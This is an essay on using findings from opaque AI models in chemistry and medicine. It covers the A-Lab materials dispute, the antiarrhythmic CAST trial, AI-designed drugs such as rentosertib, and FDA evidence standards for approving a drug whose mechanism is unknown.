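Jürgen Bajorath, a computational chemist, warns about this difference in the University of Bonn's *AI in the natural sciences* (2025). A program that recognises cars in photographs might rely on the wheels and windscreen, or on the roof aerial, in which case it could also mistake a radio for a car. People would spot that error because they know what a car is, but chemists looking at a new class of molecules are often like someone who has never seen a car. Bajorath says that current models "understand essentially nothing about chemistry" and use any feature that separates one group of molecules from another, relevant or not.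 Their predictions can still be correct.

A laboratory that only wants to use halicin does not need to know why the network selected it. The explanation matters when chemists want to use it to design other molecules. For example, if an explanatory tool shows that the network relied on a certain ring of atoms, a chemist might build ten new molecules around that ring. All ten could fail if the ring merely happened to be common among the active molecules in the training set. Bajorath therefore advises researchers to ask first whether the feature could plausibly cause the effect, and then to make and test the suggested molecule along with others that share the feature.

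Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, proposes much the same rule as Duede, that opaque AI may suggest a result but should not be used to confirm it. The chemist August Kekulé credited a dream about a snake with giving him the ring shape of benzene, but the dream is not evidence for or against the idea. The antibiotic researchers followed this rule, but an automated chemistry laboratory in Berkeley did not, at least at first, and its results led to a long dispute.

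### The A-Lab and the question of what it had made

In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that in 17 days their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted. The targets came from databases of materials that calculations predict to be stable. AI models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product.

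The A-Lab then identified what it had made using X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. AI models compared each pattern with those expected for the target and for known compounds, and an automatic fitting procedure checked the match. The A-Lab counted a synthesis as successful if the target made up more than half of the sample.

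Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found errors in 35 of the 36 samples that met the threshold of one half:

| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
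| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common error is mistaking a known disordered crystal for a new ordered one. In many crystals, two kinds of metal atom share the same positions at random. The databases contain only ordered structures, with each kind of atom in its own place, so an ordered version of a familiar material can appear in them as a new compound. One of the A-Lab's targets contained tin, antimony and lead. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions give nearly identical patterns. Chemists had described the disordered version, which is related to the pigment Naples Yellow, in the 1980s.

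Leeman and colleagues attribute the problem to testing that looks only for confirmation. The A-Lab found that an X-ray pattern was compatible with its target but did not adequately check whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or a mixture of the two would explain it as well. X-rays can sometimes tell two candidates apart. For a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the predicted ordering of atoms would have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the peak was missing. When X-rays cannot distinguish the candidates, a laboratory has to use another technique.

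The gap was in the first entry on the list, identity, rather than in the mechanism. Nobody needed to know why the powders reacted as they did, and an explanation would have been little use without knowing what the reaction had produced.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes out of 57 targets. They refitted every pattern by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this reanalysis.

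That settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, but the two groups still disagree about what counts as a success. The corrected paper accepts a sample if it contains either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, while Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence of the order that would make the compound new. The difference matters more to anyone relying on properties calculated for the ordered structure than to someone who wants more of the same powder and can measure its properties directly.

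Even on the corrected count, the A-Lab's results show how much depends on the recipe. Only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced their target. Many of the failures involved slow reactions, and people obtained two more of the targets by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Chemists routinely regrind powders, but the A-Lab did not have that option.

### When checking is cheaper than explaining

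Checking a result takes less work than explaining it when the test is both quick and decisive. Testing enterololin on a dish of bacteria gives a clear answer in about a day, while working out its mechanism took six months even with help from AI. The A-Lab's X-ray test was quick but often not decisive, and the argument over what it had shown lasted more than two years. The fusion controller passed a decisive test of stability in two seconds, but that test could not show whether the machine would survive repeated use.

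Rare faults take many runs to detect. If a procedure goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, a laboratory needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, because the chance of 3,000 runs without a fault is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A fault ten times rarer would take ten times as many runs. At the A-Lab's pace of 353 recipes in 17 days, 3,000 runs would take nearly five months.

Explaining a result is sometimes faster than reproducing it. Krenn and Zeilinger worked out the ten-dimensional state in only a few days, probably much less time than a laboratory would have needed to build the experiment. Even when each check takes little effort, checking every result can take too long. Chemists have made only several hundred of the millions of predicted materials, according to the review *From prediction to realization*.

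The kidney molecule's effect is hard to reproduce because it is slow. A study in rats would be faster than a trial in people, but researchers would still have to wait for the rats' kidneys to deteriorate. If they found that the molecule works by relaxing a small artery and lowering the pressure on the kidney's filter, they could measure that pressure within hours and reject a bad batch or a wrong dose the same day. They would still need to run the slow test at least once to find out whether lowering the pressure protects the kidney.

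## Testing an unexplained treatment in people

Suppose the slow rat study shows that the kidney molecule protects the animals' kidneys. The hospital still doesn't know whether the molecule is safe for people, how much a patient should take, or whether it slows the disease in humans. Drug developers answer these questions in a fairly fixed order: safety studies in animals, a first dose in a few volunteers, a search for the right dose, and then trials in patients, the last of which are large. They can do all of this without knowing how the molecule works, but every step is harder.

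### Animal studies and the first dose

Animal safety testing developed partly in response to a poisoning in the United States, caused when a manufacturer dissolved a sulpha drug in a toxic solvent. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* (Andrade, Bento and colleagues, 2016) lists what researchers afterwards wanted to know before anyone took a new substance: its composition, purity and method of preparation; the results of single and repeated doses in several species; the state of the animals' organs under a microscope, especially the kidneys and liver; how the body absorbs and excretes the substance; and what it interacts with. Nobody had to explain how the substance produces its benefit. Andrade and colleagues accept that developers can begin without knowing a drug's target, though they consider this knowledge important later on.

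Knowing the target would help toxicologists choose which animals to test. Andrade and colleagues warn that a protein may be found in different tissues in an animal than in a person, or take part in different processes. If toxicologists knew that the kidney molecule binds a protein in artery walls, they could pick a species in which that protein does the same job as in people. Without knowing the target, they have to test more than one species and hope that any danger to people shows up in at least one of them.

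Toxicologists base the first human dose of an unexplained drug on animal results. They take the highest dose that did no visible harm, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide by a safety factor, commonly ten. If rats tolerated 50 milligrams of the kidney molecule per kilogram of body weight, dividing by the standard conversion factor of about 6 would give a human equivalent of 8 milligrams per kilogram. A tenth of that is 0.8 milligrams per kilogram, or about 48 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. A few volunteers take this amount, and if nothing goes wrong, the next group takes more.

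When toxicologists know a drug's target, they can make a second estimate of a safe starting dose. They measure the smallest amount of the drug that affects the target protein in human cells, and start below that level if it is lower than the dose the animal results suggest. The animal estimate is least reliable for a drug whose target behaves differently in people, and without knowing the target, nobody would recognise such a drug.

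### Choosing the dose, the patients and the outcome

Researchers who know how a drug works can compare doses by measuring an early step in its action instead of waiting for the final result. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes a trial of rentosertib, a drug the company designed with AI for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. For 12 weeks, 54 patients took one of three regimens of the drug and 17 took a placebo. The researchers tested the patients' lungs and measured blood proteins involved in scarring and inflammation. The level of one protein, which the body uses to make collagen, fell in all three drug groups, with the largest drop at the highest single dose.

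For the kidney molecule, the pressure on the kidney's filter could serve this purpose, but only if someone knew that the molecule lowered it. Otherwise, each dose needs its own group of patients, and doctors have to follow them until their kidneys have deteriorated enough to show a difference between the groups.

A known mechanism can also suggest which patients to treat. Without one, the safest plan is to enrol a broad range of patients and look for differences among them afterwards, but the groups soon become too small for reliable comparisons. About half of the patients in the rentosertib trial were also taking one of the two standard drugs for the disease. Insilico Medicine analysed them separately and found a similar trend, but acknowledged that it would need larger trials to confirm this.

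Researchers who think they know how a drug works can be misled about which outcome to measure. They may be tempted to use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. A trial with a surrogate is usually shorter and smaller, but it shows that patients benefit only if the surrogate is linked to the benefit, and cardiologists in the 1980s were wrong about such a link.

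### Two heart drugs that did what theory predicted

After a heart attack, the ventricles often produce extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone restores a normal one. Flecainide and encainide suppress the extra beats by blocking sodium channels in the heart, so they seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths.

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack would save lives.

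The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the main results of CAST. The researchers enrolled 1,498 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and assigned 755 to flecainide or encainide and 743 to a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of dying (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Their risk of dying from a disturbed heart rhythm was 3.6 times that of the placebo group. A follow-up trial of a third drug, ethmozine, ended in 1992 because that drug also raised mortality.

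The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended. Cardiologists knew which channels the drugs blocked and could see the effect on a heart recording, but they wrongly assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

A smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide, shows how easily researchers could miss this. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. After six weeks, 9 patients on lorcainide and 1 on the placebo had died. Among the survivors whose hearts the researchers could still record, 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on the placebo had severe rhythm disturbances. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

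### Why chance assignment works

CAST was able to show that the drugs were killing patients, without showing how, because it assigned patients to treatment at random. If doctors had decided who took flecainide, they might have given it to the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Random assignment does not depend on a patient's age, habits or genes, or on causes of death that nobody has discovered yet. The two groups therefore differ only by luck and by treatment, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

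Suppose lorcainide made no difference to survival. Then the ten patients who died would have died on either treatment, and chance alone decided how many of them were in the lorcainide group. The most likely number is five, since the groups were almost equal in size. If 95 patients are divided at random into groups of 48 and 47, the probability that at least nine of those ten land in the lorcainide group is about 0.8%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference in deaths, and the calculation requires no knowledge of sodium channels.

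The calculation holds only for the groups as they were randomly assigned. It applies to deaths, because the researchers knew which of the assigned patients had died, but not to the comparison of rhythm disturbances, which left out everyone who had died or dropped out. If lorcainide killed the patients with the worst rhythms, the survivors would look healthier for that reason alone. A trial can also mislead if patients or doctors know who is taking the drug and this affects what they report, so researchers use a placebo and keep the assignments secret.

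A well-run trial of the kidney molecule would work in the same way. If 1,000 patients on the molecule lost kidney function half as fast as 1,000 on a placebo, doctors would have good reason to believe that the molecule had caused the difference. They would know the average effect in those patients at that dose, but not whether all of them had benefited a little or half of them a great deal.

### Harms too rare for a trial to find

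Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug harms a proportion *p* of the people who take it, the chance that none of *n* patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no cases are seen, the highest value of *p* still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest compatible rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

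If none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain harm, it could therefore still affect as many as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 people if a million later took the drug. Only patients who took the drug count towards *n*, so if half of the 3,000 took a placebo, the rate could be as high as 1 in 500. For the 54 patients who took rentosertib in the 12-week trial, the upper limit is about 1 in 18.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the harm appears during the trial and that doctors recognise it. Some harms take years to develop. Others, such as heart attacks, also happen to people who don't take the drug, so doctors have to compare rates between people who take it and people who don't, which requires many more patients than noticing a single unusual case. The FDA made a similar point in draft guidance in June 2026. *Key FDA Updates* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, summarises it as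 saying that a trial large enough to establish that a drug works may not provide enough data on its safety.

Knowing how a treatment works can help researchers predict which patients it might harm. If they knew that the kidney molecule lowers the pressure on the kidney's filter, they would expect it to be riskier for patients in whom that pressure is already low, perhaps because of dehydration or another drug. A trial might include so few of these patients that none came to harm. Researchers who suspected the problem could still test the molecule in dehydrated animals and warn doctors before a patient fell ill.

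Knowing a drug's target also lets doctors learn from other drugs that share it. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is now reviewing, has the same target as Sotyktu, which has been approved since September 2022, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill*. If Sotyktu caused a rare harm by blocking that target, doctors would know to watch for it with zasocitinib. They could therefore draw on evidence from many more patients than the zasocitinib trials alone provide. Doctors couldn't do this for the kidney molecule, because nobody would know which drugs share its target.

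Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that genetics is another source of warnings. If people born with a weak version of a protein tend to develop a particular illness, a drug that blocks the protein might cause the same illness.

Researchers can use some of this knowledge even for an unexplained drug. Drugs that block hERG, a potassium channel in the heart, can cause a rare and sometimes fatal rhythm disturbance, so toxicologists routinely test new compounds on that channel. They could test the kidney molecule in the same way without knowing how it helps kidneys. But such screening only covers harms that scientists have already traced to a cause.

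### Do explained drugs succeed more often?

Minikel and colleagues estimate that about 10% of drugs that enter human trials are eventually approved. They tested whether genetic evidence about a drug's target improves the odds of approval.

The study looked at pairs of a target and a disease, such as a certain protein and type 2 diabetes. A pair had genetic support if variation in the target's gene was associated, in human studies, with the same disease or a very similar trait. Pairs with genetic support went all the way from the first human trials to the market 2.6 times as often as pairs without it. If 8 in 100 unsupported pairs succeeded, for example, about 21 in 100 supported ones would.

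The details fit the idea that the advantage comes from knowing about causes. It was greatest in the middle and late trials, which test whether a drug works, and smallest in the first trials, which mainly test safety. It was also larger, at 3.7, for evidence from a database of inherited diseases, where a fault in one gene is usually known to be the cause. The advantage was smaller when researchers were less sure which gene was responsible for an association.

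This is good evidence that information about causes helps developers choose what to test, but weaker evidence that they need a mechanism. Genetic support shows that a gene matters in a disease, not how a drug acts on it, and a target can have a well-understood role without any genetic support. About 7% of the pairs that reached human trials had such support, so even at 2.6 times the usual success rate they would account for only about one in six of the successes. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that earlier studies of this kind looked back at drugs that developers had mostly chosen for other reasons, so it is unclear how much developers would gain by choosing targets for their genetic support. The same caution applies here.

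The history of drug discovery also counts against relying on a known target. In target-based screening, developers choose a protein and look for molecules that act on it. In phenotypic screening, they look for molecules that have a useful effect on cells or animals and work out the target later, if at all. *How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) covers 50 small-molecule drugs, approved by the FDA between 1999 and 2008, that were the first to work in a new way. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of them and target-based screening 17, although the industry had concentrated on targets during that period.

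The count does not show which route is more efficient, because it leaves out the projects that failed. It also depends on how you classify a drug whose developers started from an effect in cells but already had a good idea of the protein involved. Swinney and Anthony selected the 75 drugs by molecular mechanism of action, so a drug that nobody could explain would have been hard to include. Their result therefore gives more support for starting drug development without a known mechanism than for finishing it without one.

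According to Andrade and colleagues, many candidates from target-based screening failed in later trials because the chosen target did not matter enough in the disease, and common diseases such as diabetes and Alzheimer's probably involve several targets at once. Flecainide similarly acted on its target as planned, but in a situation where doing so did not help.

### Whether a trial is enough

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what CAST and similar cases imply. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need evidence both that the treatment and the outcome are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Jeremy Howick uses the antiarrhythmic drugs to argue that statistical evidence is a better basis for treatment decisions than mechanistic evidence.

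Bennett Holman replies that the case does not support this conclusion, because it leaves out the drug companies. He argues that their financial interests distorted the evidence doctors relied on, making the episode an example of massive sponsorship bias. If so, it shows less about mechanisms in general than about what happens when people with a stake in the outcome promote a mechanism that suits them. This is a fair objection to using CAST to judge between two kinds of evidence. It doesn't justify the reasoning that led doctors to prescribe the drugs, though, since even disinterested cardiologists would have needed a trial to find out whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

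The disagreement is narrower than it appears, at least for a drug like the kidney molecule. Russo and Williamson require evidence that some mechanism exists, not a description of it. A large randomised trial can supply that evidence indirectly, because once the researchers have ruled out luck and bias, the remaining explanation for a difference between the groups is that the molecule does something in the body. Read this way, their view does not rule out using an unexplained drug. Direct evidence of a mechanism matters more when the trial is small or flawed, and the FDA's draft guidance lists it among the kinds of evidence that could support a single trial.

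Trials are less useful for deciding who else should take the drug, and CAST led to a long argument about this. The patients in the trial had all had heart attacks. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for then avoiding the drug in people with many other heart conditions, such as diseases of the heart muscle, without direct evidence that it harmed them. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports on 236 patients who took flecainide for rhythm disturbances that start above the ventricles. Their survival over six years did not differ significantly from that of 154 patients at a research clinic, which the review takes as proof that the excess deaths in CAST do not extend to this group. The comparison was not randomized, so the evidence is much weaker than CAST's, but it suggests that the danger depends on the state of the heart.

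If cardiologists had known exactly how flecainide killed patients after a heart attack, they could have asked whether the same conditions existed in a patient with a different disease. Without that knowledge, they had to choose between avoiding a drug that might help and running more trials. Doctors who prescribed the kidney molecule would face the same choice for every patient unlike those in the trial.

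### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had found or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Several are in late trials, and one is under review. These drugs might seem the natural test of Carter's claim that discoveries must be interpretable before people can use them.

| Drug | Condition | Target | What AI did | Status in November 2026 |
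|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | TNIK, an enzyme | Picked the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 trial under way |
| Zasocitinib | Plaque psoriasis | TYK2, an enzyme | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | TSLP, a signalling protein | Improved an antibody's binding and staying power | Two phase 3 trials under way |

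Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. In two large psoriasis trials, 69% to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Its mechanism is well known. It blocks TYK2, which Takeda, the company developing the drug, describes as a key mediator of signals that drive psoriasis, including IL-23. Another drug that blocks TYK2, Sotyktu, had already been approved. Even the role of AI is in dispute. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research has said he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug".

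GB-0895 is an even weaker test because its developer, Generate Biomedicines, had to know the drug's target, TSLP, before designing it. The company used AI to make an antibody bind more tightly to TSLP and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months.

Rentosertib is the most interesting of the three because AI also chose its target. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes how its software combined molecular data from scarred tissue with analyses of biological networks, published papers and patents, and ranked TNIK first among the enzymes of its type. Researchers had studied TNIK for years as a possible cancer target, but no earlier fibrosis treatment had acted on it.

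Once the software had proposed TNIK, people could investigate it by ordinary means. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company tested the drug in animals, then in 78 healthy volunteers. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, describes TNIK as combining several signals that activate fibroblasts, the cells that lay down scar tissue. The changes in blood proteins during the patient trial fit this account, but they could also have occurred because the drug helped patients in some other way.

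It is less certain whether rentosertib works. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 12-week trial, which mainly tested safety. Among the 18 patients on the highest single dose, the amount of air they could force from their lungs rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). Among the 17 on the placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, with a margin of about 125 either way, calculated roughly from these intervals, so it could be due to chance. The measurement also varies a lot even without treatment. Two patients' readings had changed by more than 600 millilitres between their first examination and the start of treatment.

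AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that the researchers called the results on quality of life "largely inconclusive". The phase 3 trial should give clearer answers. Its first patient took a dose in September 2026, and the company expects to enrol 320 patients for a year each, presumably with about half on a placebo. According to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, the main outcome is how fast lung capacity declines. The trial's registry entry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for results.

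Rentosertib is therefore almost the opposite of an unexplained finding. Researchers have a plausible account of how it would work but do not yet know whether it does. If it fails, the most likely reason is that blocking its target does too little for patients, a common problem that using AI does not prevent. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-made drugs have tended to do better than others in the first human trials but that the advantage may not last. One Verge Genomics candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

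None of the three drugs in late development tests Carter's strong claim, since people can name each drug's target and say why acting on it might help. For each drug, the developers chose a protein first and then looked for something that would act on it. An AI-made drug that works for no known reason is more likely to come from phenotypic screening, which led to halicin.

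## Getting an unexplained drug approved

If the kidney molecule succeeds in a large trial, the FDA could approve it for sale in the United States even if the company applying has no idea how it works.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a company applying for approval of a new drug to show that the drug is safe when used as labeled. The company must also show that its factories and methods preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity, and provide "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the company claims. None of these requirements involves explaining how the drug works. They are close to the minimum that anyone needs to know to use a finding.

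The Act defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. The FDA explains in its draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), that these investigations are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, placebo effects and biased observation. A randomised trial with a placebo can do that even if nobody knows how the drug works.

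An unknown mechanism can still count against a drug when the FDA judges its safety. Every drug has adverse effects, so the agency weighs the benefits against the risks and considers how uncertain both are. Reviewers of the kidney molecule could not use its mechanism to predict or rule out particular harms, so they might ask for a larger or longer trial.

European rules are similar. Regulators must refuse a medicine if its risks outweigh its benefits, if the company has not adequately shown that it works, or if its composition differs from what the company declared. Companies describe the mechanism in the official product information if they know it. The European Medicines Agency, like the FDA, has approved some drugs with unclear mechanisms.

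### What the label must admit

If nobody knows how a drug produces its benefit, the company must say so on the label. The rules, described in the FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), require every prescription drug's label to have a subsection on mechanism of action. In it, the company must summarise what researchers have established at each level they know about, from the cell or receptor through the tissue and organ to the whole body.

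The rule therefore allows for partial understanding. A company can describe on the label what a drug does to a receptor and say that nobody knows how this helps the patient. If a drug treats two diseases in different ways, the company must describe both mechanisms. In a neighbouring subsection on the drug's measurable effects on the body, the company must also say if it has no relevant data.

Companies must also leave speculation off the label. The FDA warns that it may be false or misleading to make claims about an untested mechanism, or to suggest without support that a mechanism makes a drug better than its rivals. This matters more now that AI systems can produce a convincing explanation for almost any result. If the idea that the kidney molecule relaxes a small artery came from a language model, the company could not print it on the label until researchers had tested it.

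### A drug with unidentified ingredients

The FDA has allowed some drugs made from plants to be only partly identified chemically, even though a company has to preserve its drug's identity.

In 2006 the FDA approved sinecatechins, an extract of green tea leaves that patients apply to genital warts as an ointment. Catechins, a family of plant compounds, make up 85% to 95% of the extract by weight. Caffeine and two other known substances account for about 2.5%. The rest, about 2.5% to 12.5%, consists of tea constituents that the label does not define. According to the label, nobody knows how the drug clears warts.

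This works because the trials tested the whole extract, so the results include any effects of the unidentified part and still apply if later batches are the same. The manufacturer has to control the leaves and the process closely enough to make that likely, and test each batch for the substances it can identify. The remaining risk is that an unidentified ingredient matters and varies between batches without anyone noticing.

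This example probably doesn't generalize far. People have drunk green tea for centuries, and an ointment exposes most of the body to much less of a substance than a daily pill does. If an AI system one day proposed a mixture of 40 new compounds, some of which chemists could not identify after making it, the FDA would have good reason to ask for a fuller analysis because the mixture would have no history of human use.

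### How a known mechanism reduces the testing

The law doesn't require a company to know how its drug works, but a company that does know may need less evidence of other kinds. For many years the FDA's default was two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The law also lets the FDA accept one such trial with "confirmatory evidence", and the agency had already approved many drugs on that basis. The June 2026 draft guidance makes this option central to a company's planning.

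Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, had argued for the change. They said that, given advances in biology and trial design, "over-reliance on two trials no longer makes sense" (quoted in Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

A company with an unexplained drug will find it hard to supply much of the confirmatory evidence that the FDA describes:

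| Evidence added to the main trial | Does it depend on the mechanism? |
|---|---|
| Trials of the same drug in a closely related disease | Partly. The FDA considers whether the drug works in a similar way in both |
| Trials of approved drugs in the same class | Yes. The FDA considers how similar the mechanisms are |
| Direct evidence of how the drug acts on the disease | Yes |
| Records of how patients fare without treatment | No |
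| Early trials of the drug itself | No, though they may also shed light on the mechanism |

The FDA generally expects the strongest confirmatory evidence to come from trials of related drugs or in related diseases. Nobody could say which drugs are related to the kidney molecule, and it has no earlier approval that could support a new one.

The FDA can also accept direct evidence of a mechanism, but it presents this as a form of flexibility and considers how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist. Scientists should understand the disease well, and the drug should clearly act on one of its main causes. The agency gives the example of a disease caused by a single faulty gene or enzyme, and a drug that corrects the fault or its consequences. Lithium would not qualify, and metformin probably wouldn't either.

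That leaves the company with two main options, a second trial or a single trial so persuasive that evidence from early trials is enough to support it. The FDA expects the single trial to enrol a broad range of patients at several sites and to measure something that clearly matters, such as death or irreversible illness. Other outcomes and the results for different groups of patients should agree with the main result, and few data should be missing.

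The trial may also have to meet a stricter statistical test. The FDA says the usual threshold may let through too many false positives when a drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, for instance "because the disease pathophysiology and drug mechanism are not well understood". At least one of those two conditions applies to the kidney molecule.

The draft is not binding. The FDA took comments on it until 22 September 2026 and still listed it as a draft in late August. It does not appear to have issued a final version since.

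### What a second trial is worth

The reason for the stricter test is a piece of arithmetic. At the usual one-sided threshold of 0.025, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. If the trial has 90% power, a drug that works has a 90% chance of passing. But neither figure is the chance that a drug which has passed actually works. That also depends on the prior probability, which is how likely the drug was to work before the trial:

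chance that it works = (0.9 × prior) / (0.9 × prior + 0.025 × (1 − prior))

In a hypothetical example, companies test 1,000 drugs with well-supported mechanisms, of which 500 work, and 1,000 unexplained drugs, of which only 50 work.

| | Prior of 50% | Prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass one trial | 450 | 45 |
| Useless drugs that pass one trial | 12.5 | 23.75 |
| Chance that a drug which passed one trial works | 97% | 65% |
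| Working drugs that pass two trials | 405 | 40.5 |
| Useless drugs that pass two trials | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a drug which passed two trials works | 99.9% | 98.6% |

After one positive trial, about a third of the successful drugs in the unexplained group would be useless. After a second positive trial, less than 2% would be useless, a smaller share than in the explained group after one. So on these assumptions, a company can make up for not knowing how a drug works by running another trial.

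It could also run one trial with a stricter threshold. To bring the unexplained drug to 97% in a single trial, the threshold would have to be 19 times stricter, or about 0.0013, because the odds against the drug were 19 to 1 instead of even. By the standard formula for a trial's size, keeping the power at 90% would then take roughly 75% more patients, which is fewer than two full trials would need. Two trials would give slightly more certainty, but they would reject 9.5 of the 50 drugs that work, compared with 5 for the single trial.

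Arnold & Porter read the June draft as also allowing a looser threshold in some cases where earlier knowledge gives good reason to expect that the drug works. If a drug had an 80% chance of working before the trial, for example, passing at a threshold of 0.05 would raise that chance to about 99%.

The calculation assumes that a drug either works or is useless, when many drugs work a little. It doesn't account for how far a result exceeds the threshold, although an overwhelming result is much better evidence than one that barely passes. It also leaves out harm, so a drug that is 99% likely to work may still not be worth taking.

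The weakest assumption is that the two trials can go wrong only by chance, and independently. Suppose that 5% of useless drugs have a side effect that lets patients tell they are taking the drug, and that knowing this makes them report feeling better. A second trial of the same design would have the same flaw. About 48 of the 950 useless drugs in the unexplained group would then pass both trials, along with about 41 drugs that work. The chance that a successful drug works would be about 46%, lower than the original calculation gave after a single trial.

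The FDA also warns that two identical trials share any flaw in their design, and says that two different ones may be more persuasive. For an unexplained drug, the second trial should use different hospitals and, if possible, measure a different outcome that patients' expectations can't influence.

Nobody knows the prior exactly, either. The 5% and 50% are only illustrations, and an unexplained drug need not start at 5%. The FDA lets early trials inform the prior, and a good early trial can raise it a great deal. An AI system's record could arguably do the same. If half of the last 40 molecules a system proposed for kidney disease had worked, 50% would be a reasonable prior for the next one, even if nobody knew how it worked. But the company would have to disclose every failure, and the new molecule would have to resemble the earlier ones. The new molecule would still need a trial, and the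 record would affect only how strict that trial should be.

### Treatments made for one patient

Some genetic diseases arise from mutations so rare that a treatment may suit only a handful of people, or one, which is too few for one trial, let alone two. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. They used a gene editor designed to correct one of his mutations, and a randomised trial was impossible because the treatment was made for him alone. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia.

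Later that year Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, proposed a way to approve such treatments. The agency developed the idea in a draft guidance of February 2026, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), which deals mainly with gene editing and treatments based on RNA. Akin Gump's *HHS Kicks Off Rare Disease Week with FDA Release of Draft Guidance* lists five conditions:

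- Researchers have identified the abnormality that causes the disease.
- The treatment acts on that cause, or on a biological pathway close to it.
- Good records exist of how the disease develops in untreated patients.
- Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target.
- Patients improve, or the disease changes course, or a biological marker known to predict benefit improves.

Together, the conditions partly replace a control group, with the records of untreated patients used instead of a placebo group. If children with a certain mutation always get worse, and a treated child gets better after tests confirm the edit, then the edit is the most likely cause. The reasoning is much weaker for a disease that sometimes improves by itself, because one good outcome could be luck.

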